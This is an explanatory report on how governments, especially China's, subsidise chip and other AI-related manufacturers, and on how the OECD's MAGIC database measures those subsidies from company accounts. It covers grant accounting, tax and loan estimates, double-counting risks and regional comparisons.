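# State Subsidies to AI Firms in China and Elsewhere, and What Firm-Level Subsidy Data Can Show

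## Kinds of subsidy and two ways of counting them

An industrial subsidy is help that a government gives to a company or an industry on terms the market would not offer. It can be money, a lower tax bill, a cheap loan or discounted land. Makers of steel, ships and aircraft have long received subsidies, as have makers of computer chips and, more recently, companies that build AI systems. It is hard to establish how much each government gives because much of the support never appears in a public budget.

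The OECD (June 2026) reported that from 2005 to 2024, large manufacturers based in China received three to eight times as much government support, relative to their sales, as those based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich market economies. The multiple varies with the OECD region used for comparison. The figure comes from the OECD's Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations (MAGIC) database, which covers 525 firms in 15 industries. Its relevance to AI depends on which AI firms are in the database and which subsidies the OECD counted. The OECD counted three kinds and omitted others that matter to chipmakers and data centres.

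### Kinds of support

The examples in the table are invented, but governments use all of these methods.

| Kind of support | What it is | Example | In MAGIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | Money the company need not repay, usually with conditions | A city pays a tenth of the cost of a new chip factory | Yes |
| Tax concession | A provision that lowers a company's tax below the normal rate | A research-heavy firm pays 15% on its profits where others pay 25% | Corporate income tax only |
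| Below-market borrowing | The saving from a loan at less than the market rate for a borrower of that risk | A state bank charges 3% where private lenders would want 5% | Yes, as an estimate |
| Below-market equity | State investment in shares on terms a private investor would not accept | A state fund buys shares in a chipmaker at a price private investors have refused | Not yet |
| Cheap land or energy | Inputs at less than the market price | A state utility sells a data centre electricity at a discount | No |
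| Public procurement | Government purchases that favour certain suppliers | A ministry buys domestic servers although foreign ones cost less | No |

A single industry can receive most of these kinds of subsidy. The SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers and so an interested party, has told the US government that China supports its chip producers with equity, below-market loans from state banks, grants, reduced utility rates, tax breaks and free or discounted land. According to the OECD, companies based in Japan, Korea and the United States benefit mainly from tax concessions, companies based in Europe receive more in grants, and companies based in China receive a large share of their support through grants and cheap loans. The kinds of subsidy counted therefore affect which countries look generous.

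For chips, the most serious omission is probably equity support. Technology companies rely more on equity than on debt, as the OECD notes, and some governments have supported their chip champions by buying shares. The OECD is working on an estimate of this support. It has partial figures for cheap energy but none for cheap land, where it lacks both the data and a satisfactory method. *About MAGIC* describes the OECD's estimates as conservative, partly because of these omissions. That is a fair description of the totals, but it doesn't tell us whether including the missing kinds of subsidy would widen or narrow the gap between China and other countries.

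State enterprises complicate the counting of subsidies because they both receive and give them. The term covers any company that the state owns, invests in or otherwise influences. When a state bank lends to a state steelmaker at below-market rates, the steelmaker benefits even though no ministry has spent anything.

### Subsidy intensity

A large company usually receives more in subsidies than a small one, so comparisons need a common scale. The usual one is subsidy intensity, which is the subsidies a company receives in a year divided by its revenue that year.

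For example, a chipmaker with revenue of $2 billion might receive a $10 million grant and save $15 million through a research tax credit. If it also pays 3% interest on $1 billion of debt when the market rate for such a borrower is 5%, it saves another $20 million. Its subsidies total $45 million, and its subsidy intensity is 45 ÷ 2,000, or 2.25%. If sales fall to $1.5 billion the next year and nothing else changes, the intensity rises to 3%, even though the subsidies still total $45 million.

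Subsidy intensity, the ratio of subsidies to sales, can change simply because sales change. The OECD points out that a 15% fall in sales inflated the ratio for 2009. In 2024, solar panel makers received less in subsidies than the year before, but their intensity rose because their revenue had dropped. Chip companies received more, but their sales grew by 30% and their intensity slipped.

The OECD weights firms by revenue when it averages their subsidy intensities, so the largest firms count most. If a second company has revenue of $18 billion and also receives $45 million, its intensity is 0.25%. The simple average of that and the chipmaker's first-year intensity of 2.25% is 1.25%. The weighted average is $90 million ÷ $20 billion, or 0.45%.

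Subsidies can also be compared with a firm's investment instead of its revenue. In OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the database, the median subsidy is 0.7% of revenue but nearly 9% of a firm's investment in plant and equipment. The paper suggests that investment may be the more relevant comparison, since governments often tie subsidies to it. Revenue works tolerably well for an established manufacturer, but it would work badly for a young AI company with almost no sales, because even a modest grant would be enormous relative to its revenue.

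### The WTO definition, and why industrial policy is wider

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures legally defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or "any public body" that confers a benefit. (A countervailing measure is an import duty that offsets another country's subsidy.) Financial contributions include grants, loans, equity, loan guarantees and uncollected tax. They also include buying goods, and supplying goods or services other than general infrastructure. A government also makes a contribution when it directs a private body to do any of these things on its behalf. Income or price support that confers a benefit is also a subsidy.

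The agreement's rules apply only if the subsidy is specific, meaning that it goes to a particular enterprise, industry or group of them. A profit tax cut for chip designers alone is specific, but a cut for every company is not. Objective criteria that apply automatically, such as firm size, do not make a scheme specific. However, a scheme open to all on paper can count as specific if a few companies get most of the money.

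Two parts of this definition complicate any comparison with China. The first is "public body", because much of the alleged support passes through state banks and other state enterprises. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2025) reports that WTO dispute rulings have favoured China's position on the role of such enterprises. The second is specificity. The OECD does not record who was eligible for each subsidy in its database, so it cannot apply the WTO test to each one, and its totals may include tax breaks that any company could have claimed. China's commerce ministry has complained that the OECD's definition "deviates from consensus" at the WTO, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report industrial subsidies one-sided amid EU trade tensions*. The complaint has some basis on specificity but less on the kinds of support, since the WTO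 agreement itself lists grants, loans and forgone tax.

Industrial policy is a much broader term. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any targeted intervention that supports specific domestic firms, industries or activities in pursuit of a national objective, and lists 58 instruments. One of its examples is India's 2023 decision to require licences for imported laptops and servers. This helps Indian manufacturers, but it is not a subsidy in the WTO sense because the government makes no financial contribution. Export bans, limits on foreign investment and local-content rules also belong to industrial policy.

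Comparing only subsidies leaves out more of American industrial policy than of Chinese industrial policy, at least by number of actions. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) reports that financial support makes up roughly 85% to 97% of the recorded industrial policy actions of China and the European Union, while the United States relies more on trade restrictions and regulatory conditions.

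### Counting what governments announce

One way to measure subsidies is to collect the programmes that governments announce or report. In principle the WTO already does this, since its rules require every member to notify its subsidies, but many do not. According to the OECD, the number of members that notified nothing rose from 26 (23% of the membership) in 1995 to 117 (70%) in 2025.

The 2025 figure overstates the problem a little, because it dates from October 2025, three months after the deadline, and governments often file late. By the end of April 2026, the number of missing 2025 notifications had fallen to 100, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026), which reprints the WTO's summary of a committee meeting. But 78 members, close to half the membership, had still not filed for 2023, so lateness explains only part of the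 rise.

China, the European Union and the United States have filed notifications for every year, as Xiang and colleagues point out, but comparisons among the three are limited by what the notifications leave out. China began to include subsidies from provinces and cities only in 2015, after a request from the EU. AJOT's *WTO cites lack of transparency on China industrial subsidies* quotes a WTO report which found that incentives from China's state-backed investment funds had "generally not been notified". The report cited estimates of the funds' resources ranging from 1.9 trillion to 6.5 trillion yuan.

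Xiang and colleagues take a more favourable view of the Chinese filings, which they tested in two ways. They found 12 new tax preferences from 2021 that clearly required notification, and China had notified all of them. They also checked the filings for subsidies that American investigators had cited in anti-subsidy cases against Chinese firms, and could match about 80% of those subsidies. This is decent evidence that China reports most of its explicit programmes. The paper acknowledges that the filings do not cover cheap loans from state banks or other implicit support, so the tests provide little evidence about these.

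Outsiders can also compile their own lists. The main one comes from Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project whose staff had logged more than 77,700 state measures since November 2008 by the time Evenett and colleagues wrote. The project and the International Monetary Fund run the New Industrial Policy Observatory, which identifies the measures that qualify as industrial policy. Global Trade Alert counts by measure. Its *Activity Tracker*, for instance, shows 13,747 financial grants and 9,944 state loans.

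The OECD objects that such counts give a tiny programme the same weight as a vast one, and that a government that publishes more gets more entries. If one government publishes 200 separate awards and another publishes only the programme under which it made 200 awards, the first appears to subsidise more. In China's own filings, for example, Xiang and colleagues counted 109 active programmes in 2014 and 446 in 2022, and they attribute the increase mainly to the inclusion of local programmes. They also found that central government programmes have an average budget of 12.6 billion yuan a year and may each combine many policies that Global Trade Alert would list separately.

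The choice of entries can change which countries rank highest. In an earlier study of the Global Trade Alert data, Réka Juhász and colleagues left out subsidies that companies had disclosed in their own reports. They found that the heaviest users of industrial policy were Germany, Japan, Brazil, the United States and Canada, and China was not in the top ten. Evenett and colleagues kept the company disclosures, which account for most of China's subsidy entries, and found that China was among the three most active users, along with the EU and the United States.

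Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026) describes a database that includes the value of subsidies "where available" so that users can go beyond simple counts. For recent years, this answers part of the OECD's criticism. But the observatory began collecting values systematically only in 2023, and it can include a value only if somebody has published it, so secretive governments keep their advantage.

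### Counting what companies receive

The alternative is to start with the companies, as the OECD does in MAGIC, which it builds mainly from annual reports, prospectuses and other company documents. It estimates the benefit of cheap loans from the interest that firms pay. This method counts grants from small cities and national ministries alike, whether or not the government announced them. It also picks up loans from state banks, which a count of announcements can easily miss. In Martín Espejo's data, grants and in-kind assistance make up 93% to 97% of China's recorded subsidy measures, whereas the OECD finds that cheap loans are an especially large part of what Chinese firms receive.

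This approach, however, works only for companies that publish accounts, in practice the largest ones, and accounting methods differ between countries. It shows how much a firm received but not what the government wanted in return, so an emergency rescue looks the same as a long-term plan to build up an industry. Companies, like governments, can also stop publishing information. Several large Chinese state-owned aerospace groups no longer put their financial statements online, so the OECD has no 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace firms.

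The phrase "Chinese subsidies" can also mislead, because MAGIC sorts firms by where they have their headquarters or main operations, which is not always where the money comes from. The OECD explains that American chip companies may receive support in China and Southeast Asia, and the database attributes that support to firms based in the United States. Chinese firms get nearly all of their support at home. The multiple of three to eight therefore compares support received by groups of companies and is not a ratio of what governments spend.

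### Which parts of the AI industry the data cover

The AI industry has roughly four parts. Chip companies design and make the processors and memory that AI systems run on. Data-centre and cloud companies buy those chips in bulk and rent out computing power. Model developers, such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China, train the AI models. Application companies build products on top of the models, such as software that drafts contracts or answers customers' questions.

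Of the companies involved in AI, MAGIC covers only chip companies and makers of the telecommunications equipment that carries data to and between data centres. The OECD chose industries that produce durable goods or industrial raw materials, and excluded services unless they come attached to a manufactured product. This leaves out cloud computing, access to AI models and most applications. The chip figures are not specific to AI, because the semiconductor industry also supplies chips for cars, phones and washing machines. Readers also cannot identify the companies that matter most for AI, because the public version, presented in the OECD's *MAGIC database of industrial subsidies*, gives results by region and keeps individual firms anonymous.

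The WTO's subsidy agreement is similarly limited. It formally covers only subsidies related to goods, as Xiang and colleagues note, although China says its own notifications go further. A government that pays part of a model developer's computing bill may therefore have no duty to report the payment. The New Industrial Policy Observatory includes digital services, and Evenett and colleagues write that Global Trade Alert has extended its monitoring to artificial intelligence. Its list of measures is the only one of the three sources that deliberately covers cloud companies and model developers, but many entries have no amount.

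## How the OECD collects and checks subsidy data from company documents

For every company and year in MAGIC, the OECD has to find the company's accounts, work out how much the company received in subsidies and convert the amount into dollars. A hypothetical Chinese chipmaker might receive 100 million yuan from its home city in 2023 towards a new machine. Its accounts for that year may show 10 million yuan of income from the grant, or none, even though it has received the full amount. The OECD's estimate for 2023 therefore depends on accounting choices as well as on how much the city paid.

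### Choosing the companies

The OECD's database includes only the world's largest groups in each industry, measured by sales, output or production capacity. A group is a parent company and its subsidiaries, and it need not be publicly listed. Version 1.0 covered 482 groups in 14 industries from 2005 to 2022. Of these, 132 were based in China, 85 in the EU, 77 in the United States and 43 in Japan. The current version extends to 2024 and covers 525 groups in 15 industries, adding heavy machinery.

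A sample of fairly few companies can cover much of an industry. According to the OECD, the 47 steel groups in its sample accounted for about half of the world's steelmaking capacity and 65% of the industry's revenue in 2022. Large companies can more easily afford to apply and lobby for subsidies, so the sample may exaggerate what an ordinary steelmaker receives. On the other hand, the OECD left out steel companies whose annual reports it could not obtain, and some of these may receive large subsidies. The sample also covers a smaller share of steelmaking capacity in OECD countries (36%) than elsewhere (62%).

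China's commerce ministry has complained of "biased sample selection", according to Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026), but its published remarks don't name any company or industry that it thinks the OECD chose wrongly. Choosing companies by size is neutral between countries on its face, but the OECD has not always described its approach as based on size alone. Its *Government Support in Industrial Sectors*, a 2023 summary of its earlier studies, suggested that in less concentrated industries such as steel, researchers should also actively seek companies from different countries. The OECD now says that it covers the largest firms "irrespective of where they are based". Outsiders can't tell how much difference this makes, because the companies are anonymous.

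Selecting companies by size biases the database in every country, because it includes companies that grew large with the help of subsidies but leaves out those that took subsidies and stayed small. The database does include some companies that later left their industry, but not small companies that failed.

### Finding the documents

If the chipmaker is listed on a stock exchange, its annual report and financial statements are normally on its website. If it is unlisted but has sold bonds to the public, the OECD can use the bond prospectus, which contains financial statements and describes the business and its owners. A company about to list its shares publishes a similar prospectus. Sustainability reports sometimes give grant figures. Researchers can also consult commercial databases such as FactSet or China's Wind.

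One reason to trust these documents is that companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. A company that receives $150 million in grants will report better profits than its sales and costs would suggest, and it has to explain why. Some companies also have a reason to advertise their support, because bond buyers know that a borrower with state backing is less likely to default. *Measuring Distortions in International Markets*, the OECD's 2019 study of aluminium, uses a 2016 bond prospectus in which the State Power Investment Corporation, a Chinese state enterprise, told investors that it "receives comprehensive and sustainable support from the PRC Government". The same company might well describe its support more modestly to a foreign trade investigator.

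Unlisted companies that have never sold bonds usually publish nothing. Some large state enterprises list only one subsidiary on a stock exchange, and its accounts leave out the rest of the group.

### Where a grant appears in the accounts

Once the researchers have the accounts, they look for grants. These are the easiest subsidy to identify, but companies can record them in several ways.

Suppose the chipmaker's new machine costs 500 million yuan, goes into use in January 2023 and lasts ten years. The first two rows below show two ways the company could record the city's 100 million yuan in its accounts. The last row shows how it would record the same sum if the city had paid it to cover costs the company had already incurred.

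| Treatment | Accounts for 2023 | Accounts for each of the next nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred income | 10 million yuan of grant income | Another 10 million yuan of grant income |
| Deduction from the asset | No grant income; the machine's recorded cost is 400 million yuan | No grant income; depreciation is 10 million yuan lower than it would otherwise be |
| Income at once | 100 million yuan of grant income | Nothing |

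Under International Accounting Standard 20 (IAS 20), a company may record a grant only when it has reasonable assurance that it will meet the conditions and receive the money. It then recognises the grant as income over the same years as the costs the grant is meant to cover. The company may record a grant towards a machine either as deferred income or as a deduction from the machine's recorded value. It may report a grant towards running costs, such as wages, as "other income" or deduct it from the expense.

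China's Accounting Standard for Business Enterprises No. 16, in the version the finance ministry issued in 2017, offers much the same choices. Companies record grants connected with their ordinary business as "other income" or deduct them from the related costs, and they record other grants as non-operating income. The standard also has a rule for interest subsidies, which help companies pay interest on their loans. If the government pays the subsidy directly to the company, the company deducts it from its borrowing costs.

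The United States had no specific rule on when businesses should record grants. According to the accounting firm KPMG, many American companies followed IAS 20 by analogy, while others borrowed the rules that charities use for donations. In November 2021 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards, required companies to disclose certain government assistance from 2022. They had to report its nature and amount, the conditions attached and the lines of the accounts that it affected. The requirement covers assistance from American and foreign governments, both local and national, but it does not specify when or where to record a grant.

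FASB issued a standard on accounting for government grants only on 4 December 2025, and it draws largely on IAS 20, as Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on the Accounting for Government Grants* explains. Public companies don't have to apply it until financial years beginning after 15 December 2028, according to EY (2025). The American accounts used for MAGIC's 2005 to 2024 figures therefore date from a period when companies could choose between quite different accounting models.

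The OECD argues that company accounts give a consistent picture of finances because most companies follow either international or American standards. That may be fair for sales and debt, but it is too optimistic for grants, because the American standards had no common treatment of them and the international standard, IAS 20, allows a choice. The OECD also acknowledges that companies have not fully complied with IAS 20's disclosure requirements. Its stronger argument is that governments' budget documents differ between countries even more than company accounts do.

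In its work on steel, the OECD warns that the grants it records do not always match the money a company received that year, and often understate it. One reason may be that companies defer grant income and report it over the life of the assets the grants pay for. If a company receives 100 million yuan every year for machines that last ten years, it reports grant income of 10 million yuan in the first year, 20 million in the second, and 100 million only in the tenth. If the grants then stop, the company goes on reporting income from them for another nine years. Grant figures based on reported income will therefore tend to be too low during a factory-building boom and too high after it. If companies instead deduct grants from the cost of their factories, the figures may omit the money altogether unless a note to the accounts gives the amount.

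Company accounts have a clear advantage because they record support a company has actually obtained. The OECD points out that when the US Congress approved $52.7 billion for chips in 2022, the approval gave little indication of which companies would benefit or when.

### Estimating the tax saving

Companies rarely report a total for their tax concessions, so the OECD has to estimate some of the saving from what they disclose. It measures how much a company saves because of particular provisions in the tax code. Finance ministries instead estimate the tax revenue a government gives up, usually for everyone who used a tax break, with no breakdown by company. Each of their estimates also covers only one country's taxes, while a multinational's saving can come from several countries.

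Suppose the invented chipmaker earns a profit of 1 billion yuan. At China's standard rate of 25% it would owe 250 million yuan in tax, but it pays only 160 million. Of the 90 million difference, 30 million arises because the company used losses from earlier years to reduce its taxable profit. Tax systems generally allow this, and the OECD does not normally count it as government support.

The other 60 million yuan comes from a subsidiary that earned 600 million of the group's profit and qualifies for a 15% tax rate, which saves it ten percentage points on that profit. However, an annual report may give the subsidiary's tax rate without giving its profit. If the researchers assumed that the subsidiary earned 300 million, they would put the saving at 30 million yuan. If they applied the 15% rate to the whole group, they would get 100 million. The OECD says such cases require "interpretation,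 judgment, and estimation".

Different standard tax rates make comparisons between countries harder still. An extra $100 million deduction for research saves a company $25 million where the tax rate is 25%, but only $12.5 million where it is 12.5%. Changes in a country's tax rate also make comparisons over time harder. When the United States cut its federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2018, the value of the same deduction fell from $35 million to $21 million.

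Many tax concessions have no immediate value to a company that makes a loss. According to the OECD, China exempts qualifying makers of relatively advanced chips (28 nanometres or below) from corporate income tax for ten years. A start-up with no taxable profit in a given year saves nothing from this exemption, so its tax concession for that year is estimated at zero.

Sometimes the researchers can't make an estimate. In steel, the OECD captured tax concessions for only about two thirds of the companies. In the wider database, some companies have figures for only one or two of the three kinds of subsidy in certain years. These gaps lower the recorded totals, and could distort comparisons between countries if they are more common among companies from one country.

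The OECD estimates the remaining component, below-market borrowing, from the company's debt, interest payments and credit rating, which it also takes from company documents.

### Converting and checking the figures

The OECD converts each amount into dollars at the year's average exchange rate. If the chipmaker spreads its grant over ten years, it has 10 million yuan of grant income and a tax saving of 60 million in 2023. These total 70 million yuan, or $10 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. Its revenue is $2 billion, so its subsidy intensity is 0.5% before any benefit from cheap loans. If the researchers instead counted the cash it received from the city, the total would be 160 million yuan and the intensity about 1.1%, more than twice as high.

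The exchange rate affects the dollar value of subsidies but not their intensity, which is their share of revenue. If the yuan weakened to 7.7 to the dollar, the same subsidies would be worth $9.1 million, but the company's revenue in dollars would shrink in proportion, so the intensity would stay at 0.5%. The database does not adjust its dollar amounts for inflation, so a rise in the total can reflect higher prices as well as more generous government support.

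OECD staff collect and verify the figures by hand. The database covers 482 groups over 18 years, or up to 8,676 company-years, and three people did most of the work of building it. A person reading the notes to the accounts can catch things that a program searching for the word "grant" would miss, but people also make mistakes and differ in their judgements. The OECD's method statement gives no error rate and doesn't state whether a second person independently repeats any of the work.

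OECD staff sometimes also use government databases to check a company's figures or fill gaps in them. The OECD's examples are the EU's public register of state aid and USAspending, which lists US federal grants and loans. It names no Chinese government equivalent. If China has no database of similar quality, the estimates for Chinese companies depend more on the companies' own reports, and the staff are less likely to discover a grant that a company failed to mention.

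### How double-counting can happen

Using several sources helps find missing subsidies but risks counting the same money twice. The example below uses the invented chipmaker again.

Suppose the city publishes a list showing that it gave 100 million yuan to one of the chipmaker's subsidiaries. The subsidiary has sold bonds, so it publishes its own accounts, which also show the grant. The parent company's accounts cover the subsidiary, so they include the grant too. Adding the three figures would give 300 million yuan. To prevent this, researchers should take the amount from the parent's accounts and use the other two sources only to check it or fill a gap. Matching the entries can be hard because the city may report 100 million yuan while the parent recognises 10 million a year. The two figures then look like different grants unless the documents name the project.

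The same subsidy can also be counted twice, once as cash and once as income. The chipmaker's cash-flow statement shows 100 million yuan coming in during 2023, and its income statement shows 10 million a year from 2023 to 2032. A researcher who counted both would record 110 million yuan for 2023 and 200 million over the decade. Switching from cash in 2023 to income from 2024 onwards would also overcount, giving a total of 190 million. Researchers can avoid both errors by using either cash or recognised income for every year.

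Interest subsidies create the most awkward overlap. Suppose the chipmaker borrows 1 billion yuan at 5%, the market rate for a company of its risk, and pays the bank 50 million yuan in interest. The city then gives it 20 million yuan towards the cost. Following the Chinese accounting standard, the company deducts this and reports an interest expense of 30 million yuan, so it appears to be borrowing at 3%. A researcher who compares that with the market rate finds a saving of 20 million yuan. If the researcher also finds the city's payment in a list of grants and adds it, the total becomes 40 million yuan, twice what the company received. The researcher can avoid this by leaving the payment out of the grants or by adding it back to the interest expense before calculating the loan rate.

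A related problem can arise under IAS 20, which requires a company to treat the benefit of a cheap government loan as a grant. A researcher who records that grant and also estimates the benefit from the low interest the company pays in cash will count the same saving twice.

The OECD's method statement addresses these issues in one sentence, which says that "care is taken to avoid double-counting" where the data mix company and government sources. This covers the overlap between the city's list and the company's accounts, but it does not explain how the OECD avoids double-counting. The OECD's 2025 paper on the database is equally brief, and neither document gives a rule for choosing between cash and income or for handling interest subsidies. The steel study warns that recorded grants differ from payments, which suggests that the OECD often uses the amounts companies recognise in their accounts,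 but the study does not state this as a general rule.

The OECD should publish a rule for handling interest subsidies, because it finds that cheap loans are an especially large part of Chinese companies' support, and the Chinese accounting standard makes it easy to count this support twice. Its staff may well apply all the rules above already, since these problems are familiar to anyone who works with company accounts, and I have no evidence here that the OECD has counted anything twice.

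### What outsiders cannot see

The OECD keeps its company records confidential, and its public figures for each industry begin only in 2010. The OECD's *Subsidies by sector* notes that the regional groupings also vary by industry to protect companies' identities. Anyone can estimate a Chinese chipmaker's subsidies from its published annual report, but they can't compare the estimate with the OECD's. China's commerce ministry says that the OECD's work lacks uniform measurement standards. The OECD describes a single method for companies from every country, but it has not released the records critics would need to test whether it applied the method evenly.

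Group accounts don't always separate a company's chip business from its other businesses. Samsung Electronics, for example, makes phones and displays as well as chips. The OECD tries to collect separate revenue and asset figures for the chip business, but a company may report its grants only for the whole group. Suppose a group has $50 billion in revenue from chips and $150 billion from phones, and receives $1 billion in subsidies for its chip factories. The subsidies equal 2% of its chip revenue but only 0.5% of its total revenue. Group totals can therefore make a diversified company look less dependent on support than a specialised chipmaker that receives the same amount.

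Corporate groups also combine subsidies from different countries into one total, so readers can't tell how much each government contributed unless the company gives a breakdown. The OECD points out that some multinationals receive more support abroad than at home.

Chinese companies are disclosing less. Many used to publish detailed lists of their grants, but now give a single total under "other income". The OECD can still use the total, but without the names of the grants and the agencies that paid them, it can't match the grants with other sources. The total can also be too low, because it omits grants that the company deducted from its costs or assets, or too high, because it may include certain refunds of value-added tax. Chinese companies record these refunds as grants, but the only tax concessions MAGIC is supposed to count are those on corporate income tax. A researcher with a detailed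 list could correct for both problems.

Some state enterprises have stopped publishing accounts online. The OECD names the airliner maker COMAC and two aerospace and defence groups, AVIC and CASIC. Without their accounts, it has no 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace. Several large Russian manufacturers have also stopped releasing accounts since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, citing a 2023 law on disclosure.

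Disclosure has improved outside China. Italy passed a law in 2017 that requires companies to publish the subsidies they receive from Italian authorities, and American companies have had to follow FASB's disclosure rule since 2022. The OECD says such changes have visibly improved the quality of reporting, so some of the recent rise in recorded subsidies outside China may reflect better reporting. Meanwhile, the disappearance of Chinese state enterprises from the data probably lowers the Chinese average, since they tend to receive more than private companies. Both changes would narrow the measured gap between China and other countries, but better reporting would do so by correcting an exaggeration, while the loss of state enterprises would make the gap look smaller than it is.

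## The OECD's case that Chinese firms receive far more

Despite these gaps in the accounts, the OECD argues in its June 2026 report that Chinese manufacturers receive more support, relative to revenue, than manufacturers based anywhere else. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that large and persistent subsidies can give companies an unfair advantage and add to excess capacity. The OECD attributes almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in global market share to subsidies, compared with 22% for growing firms in general.

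The OECD found that companies in the database, across all regions, received $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue. The dollar total was higher only in 2023, and the share of revenue was higher only in 2009. Inflation accounts for part of the long-term rise, since the 2024 total is $94 billion at 2015 prices. But the OECD regards the recent increase as more lasting than the 2009 peak, which came during a collapse in sales.

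### The gap between regions

The long-run averages below come from *Chinese firms’ overseas expansion fuelled by government subsidies*, Xu's news article on the report. The 2024 figures come from *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

| Firms based in | Average subsidy intensity, 2005–24 | Subsidy intensity, 2024 |
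|---|---|---|
| China | Nearly 2.5% | 3.1% |
| North America | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Europe | Below 0.5% | About 0.5% |

At the 2024 rates, a Chinese company with $10 billion in revenue would receive $310 million, a North American company of the same size $120 million and a European one about $50 million.

The lower end of "three to eight times" matches the comparison with North America, since 2.5% divided by 0.9% is about 2.8. The upper end implies that firms in the least subsidised OECD region averaged about 0.3%. North American firms now receive more than they used to, so the Chinese rate in 2024 was 2.6 times theirs, slightly below the long-run multiple of 2.8. But the gap between the two rates had widened from about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

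China's income level doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to the OECD, firms based in Brazil, India, Indonesia and other non-OECD economies received about as much in subsidies, relative to revenue, as North American firms.

The large number of Chinese firms making steel and aluminium, which many countries support, also explains little of the gap. BOFIT reports that Chinese firms received distinctly more than others in every industry in the database, except solar panels in 2023 and 2024, when manufacturers in OECD countries received more as Western governments tried to reduce their dependence on Chinese panels. Wind turbines are a more typical case. The worldwide average is around 1% of revenue, while Chinese turbine makers have received more than 2% throughout the past 15 years and more than 5% in several of those years.

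The OECD also cites two earlier studies whose findings are consistent with its own, one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and one from the French research institute CEPII.

### Grants, tax concessions and cheap loans

Below-market loans account for more than half of the 3.1% that Chinese firms received in 2024. BOFIT attributes 1.7 percentage points to these loans, 0.8 to grants and 0.6 to tax concessions.

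Loans matter even more in the long-run average. Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, report that the OECD estimates subsidies to Chinese firms at 2.4% of revenue for 2005 to 2024, of which 1.6 points came from cheap loans. They work at a Chinese think tank and reject the OECD's loan estimates. They say that without these loans Chinese firms would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere.

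That is roughly true of the long-run comparison with North America, because the remaining 0.8% is close to the North American total of 0.9%. It isn't true of the comparison with Europe, where all three kinds of subsidy together came to less than 0.5%. It is also less true of recent years, since Chinese firms' grants and tax concessions alone came to 1.4% of revenue in 2024, more than the North American total and nearly three times the European one. The size of the OECD's multiple therefore depends heavily on the loan estimates, but its 2024 figures would still show Chinese firms receiving more even if it left out their loans.

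Outside China, tax concessions and grants matter more than cheap loans. The OECD finds that American, Japanese and Korean firms rely mainly on tax concessions, generally for research and for investment in plant and equipment. European firms depend more on grants but also receive some cheap loans.

North American firms' long-run average also includes substantial below-market borrowing, but almost all of it dates from the US government's rescue of carmakers in 2008 and 2009. The Treasury lent General Motors and Chrysler a total of $63.5 billion. The OECD counts the interest they saved, not the loans themselves, but the saving was large enough to raise the average for the whole region. Without the rescue, the long-run gap between Chinese and North American firms would be wider.

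Chinese firms' cheap borrowing also rises in bad times. It jumped in 2015, when steel and aluminium prices were falling and the Chinese steelmakers in the database were losing money. But unlike firms elsewhere, Chinese firms borrow cheaply in ordinary years too. The OECD attributes this to a financial system in which state banks issue most corporate loans, at rates close to China's one-year lending benchmark. How much of this is a subsidy depends on the base rate chosen for the comparison, which Chinese economists dispute.

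### Why the OECD calls its estimate conservative

In its key messages, the OECD calls both the total amount of subsidies and the multiple of three to eight "a conservative estimate". It points out that it leaves out some kinds of subsidy and makes cautious assumptions, for example when it estimates the benefit of cheap loans.

The omissions make the multiple too low only if the missing support favours Chinese firms by a larger multiple than the support already counted. This is plausible for land. BOFIT notes that the International Monetary Fund, in an assessment earlier in 2026, put China's industrial subsidies at roughly 4% of GDP and found extensive land subsidies. However, the Fund used a different method, so its land figure cannot simply be added to the OECD's estimate.

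The evidence on equity is more mixed. Chinese government guidance funds have invested in many favoured companies, and the largest chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has backed firms throughout the semiconductor industry. But the OECD also gives examples from its own member countries. A Japanese state-backed fund bought 69% of the chipmaker Renesas in 2013, when the company was making large losses, and the US Treasury temporarily held 61% of General Motors.

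An OECD study of 33 large groups in heavy industry found that many of the biggest beneficiaries of energy subsidies were based in the Gulf states. The true multiple is likely higher given the evidence on land and equity, but the OECD has not yet published estimates that would confirm this.

### Chips and telecom equipment

Semiconductors, the industry in the database closest to AI, are among its five most heavily subsidised. The OECD estimates that subsidies to chip companies worldwide averaged just over 2% of revenue from 2005 to 2024. The ratio fell slightly in 2024 only because chip sales grew by 30%, faster than subsidies. Chinese chip companies received subsidies worth nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022. BOFIT reports a rate of more than 8% in recent years, the highest of any Chinese industry in the database.

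Chip companies outside China are also receiving more subsidies. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* reports that subsidies have risen considerably relative to revenue since at least 2020, with increases in most regions. It also reports large differences between companies, so a regional average may be a poor guide to what any one chipmaker receives.

The high Chinese percentages also apply to a fairly small part of the industry, because companies based in OECD countries had more than 80% of the chip market in 2022, according to the OECD. A Chinese chipmaker with $5 billion in revenue and subsidies equal to 10% of revenue would receive $500 million, while a foreign rival with $50 billion in revenue and subsidies equal to 2% would receive $1 billion. Although the Chinese company depends more on its subsidies, the rival has more public money to invest in new factories.

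Company size may explain some of the gap too. Across the whole database, smaller firms tend to receive more relative to revenue. The OECD suggests this is partly because many grants pay for a project of a given size, whatever the size of the company. The published regional averages are not adjusted for company size.

Technology companies borrow relatively little, so cheap loans make up a modest share of their support, smaller than that of tax concessions. The dispute over Chinese interest rates therefore probably matters less for chips than for steel.

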